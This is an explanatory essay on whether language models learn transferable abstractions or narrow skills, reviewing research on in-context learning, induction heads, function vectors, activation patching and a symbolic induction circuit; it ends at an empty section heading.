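# Whether language models learn general abstractions or narrow skills: the evidence from in-context learning

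## What in-context learning is and how an abstraction would show

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a large model given the text "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty", even if its developers never trained it specifically to find opposites. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what it shows. Some think the model has learned a general concept of opposites that it can apply to almost any word, in almost any phrasing of the prompt. Others think it has learned many narrow skills and the prompt only selects the right one. A third group thinks that training produces both kinds of solution and that they compete.

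Both readings predict the same answer for "clean", but they differ on cases that training left out. A model with a general notion of opposites should handle unfamiliar words and formats, while a model with only a set of habits should fail on them, even if it does well on familiar material. High scores on ordinary tasks therefore can't show which reading is right.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

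Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Much of the research on their internals uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position in the text on its own.

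None of these components replaces the vector at a position. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream, and for one position it looks like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the antonym prompt, the final position is the last arrow, and the model predicts "dirty" from the vector there.

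Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier position and adds the weighted sum of their transformed contents to the residual stream at the current position. Without heads, a transformer could only predict each token from the one just before it. Any information about "hot" and "cold" in the vector at the last arrow therefore came through attention heads, so researchers studying how a model picks up a task from examples tend to look at heads first. Heads are also easy to experiment on because the residual stream is a sum. A researcher can replace one head's contribution, or add a vector from somewhere else, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

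### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

In-weights learning is what a model learns in training and stores in its weights. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After training ends, the weights no longer change.

The antonym prompt draws on both kinds of learning. The model learned in training that "dirty" is the opposite of "clean", and the examples only show that the task is to give opposites. A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, locates some of the stored knowledge in attention heads whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". A correct answer to a prompt like this can therefore involve a lot of recall and little learning from the prompt.

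Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, separated in-context learning from in-weights learning more cleanly. They trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight images with labels, followed by a ninth for the model to label. To measure in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so the weights could not contain the answer and a guess would be right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but kept the queried character out of the context, so only the weights could supply the answer and a guess would be right about once in 1,600 tries. Many of their models did well on one measure and badly on the other.

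In-context learning became a major research subject with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that it could do many language tasks from a few-shot prompt, which gives some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. (An "n-shot" prompt has n examples; a zero-shot prompt has none.) On some tasks it matched or beat systems trained for that task alone. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Across most tasks, the benefit of examples grew with model size. On other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises tasks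 from training, and suspected that the answer varies by task. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still lists in-context learning as poorly understood.

In-context learning does not change a model's stored weights, but the context acts like a temporary edit to them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered perceptron weights. The effect disappears when the prompt is removed. In-context learning and training therefore differ in where the information is kept and for how long, but not necessarily in the type of computation.

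Some researchers also think the few-shot setting is too small a target. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count any use of context that non-trivially lowers prediction error. Their definition compares the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far, $o_1, \dots, o_t$, with the best one that sees only the current item and its position, $t$. In-context learning is possible wherever the whole sequence gives a lower expected error, or loss:

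$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[L(\pi^*(o_t,t))\right]$$

The definition includes position to rule out trivial cases, such as a model that recites one fixed sequence. Following an instruction counts as in-context learning under this definition, and so does predicting a plural verb after "Boys who Fred chases", because the model has to use a noun from several words back. Few-shot learning is then one of many kinds of in-context learning, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may develop from simpler skills such as resolving pronouns and continuing parallel sentences.

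They concede that so broad a definition can make the term look empty. Even very crude systems meet it. A model that only counts which words tend to follow which short phrases uses context to lower its error, and nobody would credit it with abstractions. Showing that a model learns in context in this broad sense therefore does not help settle whether models learn abstractions. It is more informative to ask how far the ability extends beyond the training data.

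### Three tests of an abstraction

An abstraction is an internal representation or procedure that a model uses for the same relation or rule across different words, formats or tasks. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a representation of "antonym" that discards surface details such as "English, multiple-choice". A narrow skill works only on inputs close to those in the model's training data. Transfer occurs when learning one task improves the model's performance on another. All three come in degrees. A representation that handles opposites in English but not in French is more abstract than a list of word pairs but less abstract than a concept of oppositeness.

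Three tests help show whether a model has an abstraction. The **novel-content test** asks whether it succeeds on content it cannot have memorised. This is hard to arrange because the training data include much of the public web. Brown and colleagues removed every benchmark example that shared a run of 13 words with GPT-3's training text, and most scores barely changed. This is decent evidence against rote recall of answers, but weak evidence that the tasks were new, since the web has many antonym lists in other wordings. Invented content makes a better test. For example, a prompt might introduce two made-up words, one for extremely heavy things and one for extremely light things, and then ask for the opposite of the first.

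The **same-representation test** compares a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, across different forms of the same task. For example, a researcher records the activations for antonym tasks in English, in French and as multiple-choice questions, and checks how similar they are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a positive result: models trained on several languages used nearly identical representations across them, and differences between languages emerged mainly in later layers. Similarity scores need careful interpretation, though. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the internal features that a text and its translation activate, and noticed that the overlap increased with the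 length of the text. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations dominate the score.

A representation can also be present without affecting the model's output. In the **causal test**, the researcher therefore inserts the representation into a new setting and checks whether the model then performs the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a simple version in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, over many antonym prompts, then added that average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word with no examples. GPT-J produced a correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Without the added average, its mean accuracy across six simple tasks of this type was 5.5%.

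The three tests support different conclusions. In the experiment with handwritten characters, a model can pass the novel-content test by finding the earlier image that most resembles the query and copying its label. An induction head (an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it) does much the same with repeated text. This kind of matching and copying is a general procedure, but it involves no concept of any particular character. Similarly, a model that handles unfamiliar words equally well in open questions and in multiple choice might use separate machinery for each format, and we couldn't tell from its answers alone.

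In real models, a representation can pass one of the other two tests and fail the other. Opiełka and colleagues examined function vectors, which are sums of attention-head outputs that make a model perform a task without examples. These vectors pass a causal test, but vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The team also built concept vectors from heads selected for representing a relation similarly across formats. These were far more stable but had almost no effect on a model given no examples in its prompt.

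Passing the causal test does not guarantee success on novel content either. Todd and colleagues stress that a function vector triggers a task but does not carry it out. The vector could be triggering a lookup in a table of memorised word pairs, and the causal test would not rule that out.

### Activation patching, ablation and steering

Most of the causal evidence comes from activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another. The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For antonyms, Opiełka and colleagues pair an intact prompt, "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", with a corrupted one, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". (The usual term for the intact prompt is "clean", which is awkward when the query word is also "clean".) The procedure then runs as follows:

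1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save the output of each attention head at the last position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the probability of "dirty". This is normally low, because unrelated pairs give no clue to the task.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved output. All later layers compute their results from the altered residual stream.
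4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new probability of "dirty". The difference is that head's causal effect.
5. Repeat for every head and for many prompts, and average.

If patching one head raises the probability of "dirty" from, say, 5% to 30%, the head's effect on that prompt is 25 percentage points. In practice, Opiełka et al. and Todd et al. insert a head's average output over many intact prompts, so the patch contains what those prompts have in common and little about any particular word pair.

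The strength of this evidence depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only components that process the difference between the two prompts. The antonym prompts share a language, a layout and a query, and differ in whether the pairs follow a consistent relation. Patching between them can identify heads that respond to the relation, but it can't show whether the same heads would be used for French prompts or multiple-choice questions. To test that, a researcher has to repeat the patching in those formats or patch from one format into another.

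The direction of copying can change whether a component appears to matter. Copying from the intact run into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads can each identify the task unaided. Restoring either one brings back "dirty", but corrupting either one alone changes nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one alone doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting either one removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models contain backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables another head and make up for part of the loss.

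*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that corrupting the prompt or scoring the effect in a different way can lead to a different conclusion about the same model. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching is less suited to broad abilities such as instruction following, because changing the instruction may change the meaning of the task, and the probability of a single token is too narrow a measure of success. This is probably one reason why so much of the evidence concerns one-word tasks like antonyms.

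Ablation is simpler. The researcher disables a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then checks what the model can no longer do. In steering, the method behind the GPT-J result, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected.

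Some researchers, including Todd and colleagues, think that training produces transferable abstractions. They point to compact vectors that trigger a task in contexts quite unlike the ones the vectors came from. Others think that training produces narrow skills and that the examples in a prompt select which knowledge to use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the examples as serving to "activate the correct part" of the knowledge already in the parameters. A third group thinks that both kinds of solution form and compete. They can point to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model that selects between a predictor based on the context and one based on the weights, so that in-context learning can emerge early in training and later fade.

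## The case that models learn abstractions that transfer

The main evidence for transferable abstractions comes from mechanisms researchers have found inside trained models. The interesting mechanisms are those that work for any words, because a table of facts about particular words doesn't help with text unlike anything in training. The simplest of these mechanisms copies sequences. Another carries information about the task from the examples in a prompt to the position where the model must answer. The most abstract appears to treat words as values of variables, much as algebra does with numbers.

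### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most in-context learning in large transformers might come from induction heads, which predict that a repeated token will be followed by the token that followed it before.

This kind of copying takes two heads in different layers. In the nonsense text "dax wug fep dax", where the model should predict "wug" next, they work like this:

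1. At position 2, a head in an earlier layer attends one place back and adds a copy of "dax" to the residual stream. The vector there now holds the current token, "wug", and also the information that "dax" came before it. The same head does this at every position.
2. At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, "dax", with the previous-token information at each earlier position, and finds a match at position 2.
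3. The induction head copies "wug" from position 2 into the residual stream at position 4, which makes "wug" a more likely prediction.

One layer is not enough for this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the current position and the position it might attend to. The vector at position 2 doesn't show that "wug" followed "dax" until a head in an earlier layer has written "dax" there.

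The procedure is the same for any pair of tokens. A memorised table of which words usually follow which in the training data would have no entries for an invented word like "dax". Olsson and colleagues take this generality as a hint that induction heads can work out of distribution, meaning on completely new word sequences, as long as the earlier part of a text is a fair guide to the later part. When it isn't, the heads make predictions less accurate. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Potter" does, and the model became worse at predicting that "Potter" once induction heads had formed.

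Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). By 5 billion tokens it had jumped to about 0.4 nats, which means roughly that the model gave the correct token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. It then stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for a large model is the first 1–2% of training. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never gained much in-context learning.

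Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, and apart from a few experiments with different data, these models all saw the same tokens in the same order. The team therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Each position in a transformer offers a vector, its key, for attention heads to match against. In the modified models, the key at position $j$ is a blend of its own key and the one before it:

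$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Each position now carries information about the previous one without needing a first head, so one layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without it. The team also disabled induction heads in small trained models. In attention-only models, which have no perceptrons, this removed almost all in-context learning.

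The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-size models, because the computation needed to ablate every head grows faster than model size, so the argument for those models depends mostly on timing. They call their overall argument "a circumstantial case" and note that the mechanism could change later in training while the score stays the same.

A more ambitious claim is that the same heads can also complete a pattern when the earlier tokens are only similar in meaning to the current ones. Olsson and colleagues found examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the later one. Another head worked on lines that followed templates, such as a month and an animal or a colour and an animal, with a label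 for the template at the end of each line. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and much less to "grey bird", even though the latter also contains "bird". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. Both heads also pass the strict test for an induction head, which uses repeated strings of random tokens.

One possible explanation is that an induction head compares whatever earlier layers have written into the residual stream. If those layers have marked "January" and "April" as months, the head can match on "month" just as it matches on a repeated word. A simple matching rule would then be as abstract as the representations it works on. But Olsson and colleagues hand-picked these few heads and treat them only as evidence that the idea is plausible. The translation head wasn't very good at directly raising the probability of the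 right word, and the team guesses that later layers use its output to do so.

### Function vectors

An induction head needs something in the prompt to copy. In "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the answer "dirty" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to carry the relation from the examples to the final arrow. Todd and colleagues first tried averaging the whole residual stream over antonym prompts, which worked about a quarter of the time. They then looked for the heads that carry the relation, to find out whether a few of them could account for the effect.

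For each task $t$, they took a set $P_t$ of prompts that the model answered correctly, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. They then patched these averages, one head at a time, into runs on prompts with shuffled answers, $\tilde{p}$, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer, $y$, went up. Averaging this rise over the set $\tilde{P}_t$ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect:

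$$\text{AIE}_{\ell j} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \Big[ f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y] \Big]$$

In this formula, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Because the score averages over many tasks, a head that helps only with antonyms gets little credit. Todd and colleagues kept the 10 highest-scoring heads of the 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads:

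$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The antonym vector and the English-to-French vector therefore come from the same ten heads in GPT-J. Only the outputs of those heads differ.

To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tried this on queries with no examples and on prompts with shuffled examples. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

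| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so 83.8% is the share of few-shot ability that the vector recovers, not accuracy on all queries. The selection of heads matters a lot, since averaging the whole residual stream recovered only 9.5% for GPT-J on the same six tasks. On 34 further tasks without examples, the function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

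A vector that worked only in lists of word pairs would be weak evidence of abstraction, so the team also tried ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The vector even raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7% after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where a synonym would be correct. The French vector came from single-word prompts, but it sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French. Results varied more across 20 other prompt layouts, averaging 40.0% without examples, and later work found that function vectors depend considerably on the prompt format they come from.

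Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only makes a certain set of words more likely. A vector for capital cities, for instance, could raise the probability of every capital and leave the model to pick the one that matches the country in the query. When they converted the vectors directly into probabilities over the vocabulary, the capitals vector favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector favoured words about reversal, such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", which are not the answers to most antonym queries. They then built artificial vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals. For capitals, the artificial vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Making certain words more likely could therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but not for antonyms.

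The effect is strong when the vector is inserted at early or middle layers and drops sharply at late ones. This fits the idea that the vector triggers computation in later layers, and so needs some layers to remain after the point where it is inserted.

If models represent tasks as abstractions with parts, it should be possible to recombine the parts. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. They then combined the three vectors to get one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

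$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

With this combined vector and no examples, GPT-J got 60% right, compared with 32% when given ten ordinary examples and 15% when given a function vector extracted directly from the combined task. But the combined vector did worse than examples on two other tasks. It got 7% against 25% when the model had to give the antonym of the last word, and 6% against 45% when it had to translate that word into French. Selecting a word from a list and transforming it seem to be separable in some tasks but not in others.

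Other researchers have found much the same thing in different ways. Todd and colleagues note that Hendel, Geva and Globerson, also in 2023, independently reported a similar effect in other models and on other tasks, using the whole residual stream. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses the same causal score to select heads in models that process images, with relations between objects as the tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) doesn't use shuffled prompts. It ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts differs from their expected output on general text, and uses those differences as function vectors. These results make it less likely that function vectors are an artefact of one method of finding heads.

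### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Induction heads and function-vector heads were now rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by giving the model a string of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how much the head attended from each repeated token to the one that had followed it the first time. They scored each head for function vectors by its causal effect on shuffled prompts. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

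In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Heads' induction and function-vector scores were still correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

This correlation makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. Disabling the top induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but some of those heads also score well for function vectors, so the drop could come from losing that second function. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, and tested the models with ten-example prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling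 function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened as models grew. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The experiment also gives some evidence of transfer. Yin and Steinhardt selected the function-vector heads with 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, although some of these were variants of tasks from the same collection. Removing the heads lowered accuracy on the 19 tasks. It should have had little effect if each task had its own heads, so the tasks must share some of them.

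The two teams measured different things, which is why this result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. A head that helps a model repeat a name from several hundred tokens earlier makes the 500th token easier to predict, but it doesn't help the model find an antonym. So heads that represent the task seem to matter more for few-shot tasks than heads that copy.

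Induction heads may still be important as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined versions of Pythia, a family of open models, saved throughout training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

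Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads give the model a crude way to use earlier text, by copying it, and that some of them later develop into more effective function-vector heads. If so, training builds one general mechanism out of another, which is a form of transfer between mechanisms, if not between tasks. This would also explain why few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do. But it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

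Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because they divide their attention. The ablations are evidence against this, because function-vector heads with little induction behaviour were very important by themselves. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work, and they say their idea that function-vector heads compute something more abstract is speculation.

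### A circuit that works with variables

A function vector tells later layers which task to do. It doesn't explain how the model worked out the task from the examples, or how it arrives at an answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the whole path for one very simple kind of rule, mainly in Llama-3.1 70B. A prompt consists of two complete lines and an unfinished one:

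```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

In each complete line, the third item repeats the first, a pattern called ABA, so the answer is "ks". In the other version of the task, ABB, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The items are random tokens from the model's vocabulary. With two complete examples, the model answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

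Yang and colleagues propose that the model gets from the prompt to "ks" in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Tokens become variables.** At the second "iac", heads in early layers compare the token with the earlier items in its line and find that it matches the first. They pass on the position of the match but not the token. The vector there now contains something like "same as the first item", which we can call A. The second "ptest" also gets the label A, although it is a different token. Yang and colleagues call these symbol abstraction heads.
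2. **The pattern continues over variables.** At the final "^", symbolic induction heads in middle layers attend to the third items of the complete lines. Both carry the label A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
3. **The variable becomes a token again.** Retrieval heads in later layers use A as a pointer. They attend to the item that has the role of A in the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it.

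This prompt would mislead an ordinary induction head. The current token is "^", which has been followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but never by "ks". The third stage also requires the model to have connected "ks" with A, even though "ks" has appeared only once and so has no earlier occurrence to match. Yang and colleagues assume that a mechanism described in earlier research makes this connection, and they rely on that research for the evidence.

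The causal test for variables uses two prompts with the same answer, "ks". The first is the ABA prompt above. The second swaps the first two items in every line, which gives the ABB prompt "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest" and "ixe ^ ks ^". The researchers ran both prompts and copied the activations of individual heads at the third items from the second run into the first. If those activations represented tokens, the patch should change nothing, because the third items are "iac" and "ptest" in both prompts. If they represented variables, the model should start to treat the first prompt as ABB and shift towards "ixe". It did shift towards "ixe", and the patch could not have carried that over as a stored answer, because "ixe" is not the correct answer to either prompt.

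The same patch at the last position identifies symbolic induction heads. To find retrieval heads, the team used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two tokens swapped, so that the answers differed and the patch should carry over the token itself. In each case they scored the effect with logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities:

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

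Here $c$ is the original run, $c^*$ the patched run, $y$ the original answer and $y^*$ the answer that the hypothesis predicts after patching. The score measures how far the model moves towards the predicted answer, so a head can have a significant score without changing the model's answer. Only a small proportion of heads had significant scores, and they were in the expected order, from early layers to late ones.

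Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. When the researchers disabled heads of any of the three kinds in order of their scores, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

Yang and colleagues tested how abstract the variables are by comparing the outputs of heads across prompts and checking whether the similarities matched the pattern expected from variables or from tokens. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.69 with the variable pattern and 0.03 with the token pattern. For symbol abstraction heads, it was 0.56 and 0.24, so some information about the particular words remains. However, a simple decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so the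 abstract information is present in a form that doesn't change with the words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out symbolic operations exactly or only approximates them.

The circuit may also explain where function vectors come from. Across all the model's heads, Yang and colleagues found that function-vector scores correlated strongly with symbolic induction scores (0.82, and 0.86 in an extended version of the paper) but only weakly with ordinary induction scores (0.13 and 0.11). They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. When they measured function-vector scores at the third item of each example rather than at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction scores instead (0.47). This suggests that the model first represents the rule within each example and then combines these representations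 when it has to answer.

This correlation neatly links two lines of research, but Yang and colleagues calculated both scores only on ABA and ABB prompts. Both scores also involve patching a head's output at the last position, so a head that carries the rule for this task should do well on both. The result shows that the function vector for this rule comes from symbolic induction heads, but not that the vectors for antonyms or French translation do.

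### What random tokens rule out

The random tokens make this experiment much stronger evidence against memorisation than most work on antonyms. A model can answer "clean →" because "clean" and "dirty" often appear together in its training data, and a function vector could trigger that lookup. No such association links "ptest" and "yi" to "ks". The two prompts in the causal test contain the same tokens in a different order, so the model can't distinguish them using knowledge about individual tokens. The answer depends only on which items match. Psychologists have used the same design to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn a rule independently of the sounds in it.

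But the experiment shows only that the model can apply a familiar rule to new words. Text and computer code are full of items that repeat immediately or after one intervening item, so training would have given the model a lot of practice at both patterns. The experiment doesn't show whether the model can learn an unfamiliar rule, or whether it needs the examples to activate the circuit.

Sameness is also an unusually easy relation for a transformer to detect. Attention measures how well vectors match, so the architecture already has most of what it needs to detect that two tokens are identical. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the circuit develop. But detecting that "lazy" and "energetic" are opposites requires knowledge learned in training.

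A sceptic could also say that the circuit only chooses whether to copy the first or second item in the unfinished line, since the answer is always one of the two. On this description, A means "the first item in the line". The circuit is still an abstraction as defined earlier, because it applies the same rule to any tokens. But it falls well short of general symbolic reasoning, which would have to handle nested rules, or answers that are not in the prompt, such as the next value of a linear function the model has never seen.

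### How widespread the circuit is

Yang and colleagues looked for the circuit in 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the ABA and ABB tasks almost perfectly with ten examples, and all of them had significant heads of each kind in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly, and the team found few symbol abstraction heads in them for ABA and none for ABB. This difference supports the claim that the newer models use the circuit to solve the tasks.

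The researchers suggest that the circuit may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. The number of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion and the smallest successful model, Gemma-2 2B, isn't much bigger. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) supports this, reporting that even a two-layer model could learn an abstract template and complete new instances of it after training on sequences made from such templates. A small network can apparently learn such abstractions if its training data require them often enough.

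To test whether the circuit handles relations other than sameness, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B two other types of task. In letter-string problems, the model had to replace the last letter of a sequence with the next one in the alphabet, changing "i j k" to "i j l", or replace the first letter with the one before it. In verbal analogies, it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. They built the prompts so that two different relations led to the same answer. For example, "idle" is a synonym of "lazy" and an antonym of "energetic". As with ABA and ABB, this let them separate heads that respond to the relation from heads that respond to the word.

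The same three stages appeared in both kinds of task, but not always in the same heads. Heads that scored highly on the ABA and ABB tasks also tended to score highly on the letter strings. For verbal analogies, the correlations were lower, and some were negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model may use different heads to carry out the same strategy in different tasks.

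## The case that models learn narrow skills one at a time

Llama-3.1 70B handles synonyms and antonyms with partly different heads, as we would expect if it had learned the two skills separately. On the narrow-skills view, a language model learns most of its abilities this way, and it succeeds at a wide range of tasks only because its training data covered a wide range of tasks. People who hold this view can accept that induction heads exist and count them as a few especially useful mechanisms among very many.

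### Buying skill with data

The case usually starts from the AI researcher François Chollet's (2019) distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. To judge that efficiency, we have to know what was built into the system (its priors), how much it has practised (its experience), how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how far those tasks differ from its practice.

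Enough data can produce skill without any such efficiency. A program that looked up its moves in a table of the best move for every possible chess position would play perfectly, but the table would be useless if one rule of the game changed. Built-in knowledge can also produce skill without that efficiency when a programmer writes the solution into the system by hand. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark Chollet introduced, says developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill, and considers skill at particular tasks a poor proxy for intelligence.

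Because language models train on so much text, a high score on general-knowledge questions might reflect a great deal of practice and very little ability to learn. In-context learning often takes only two or three examples, but it is efficient learning only if the model couldn't already do the task before seeing them.

Chollet's argument shows that high skill and narrow learning can go together, but not that they do in language models. That depends on what training produces. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet's definition holds, though it treats such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. The distinction between skill and efficiency is useful whichever of them we call intelligence.

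### A smooth curve made of separate steps

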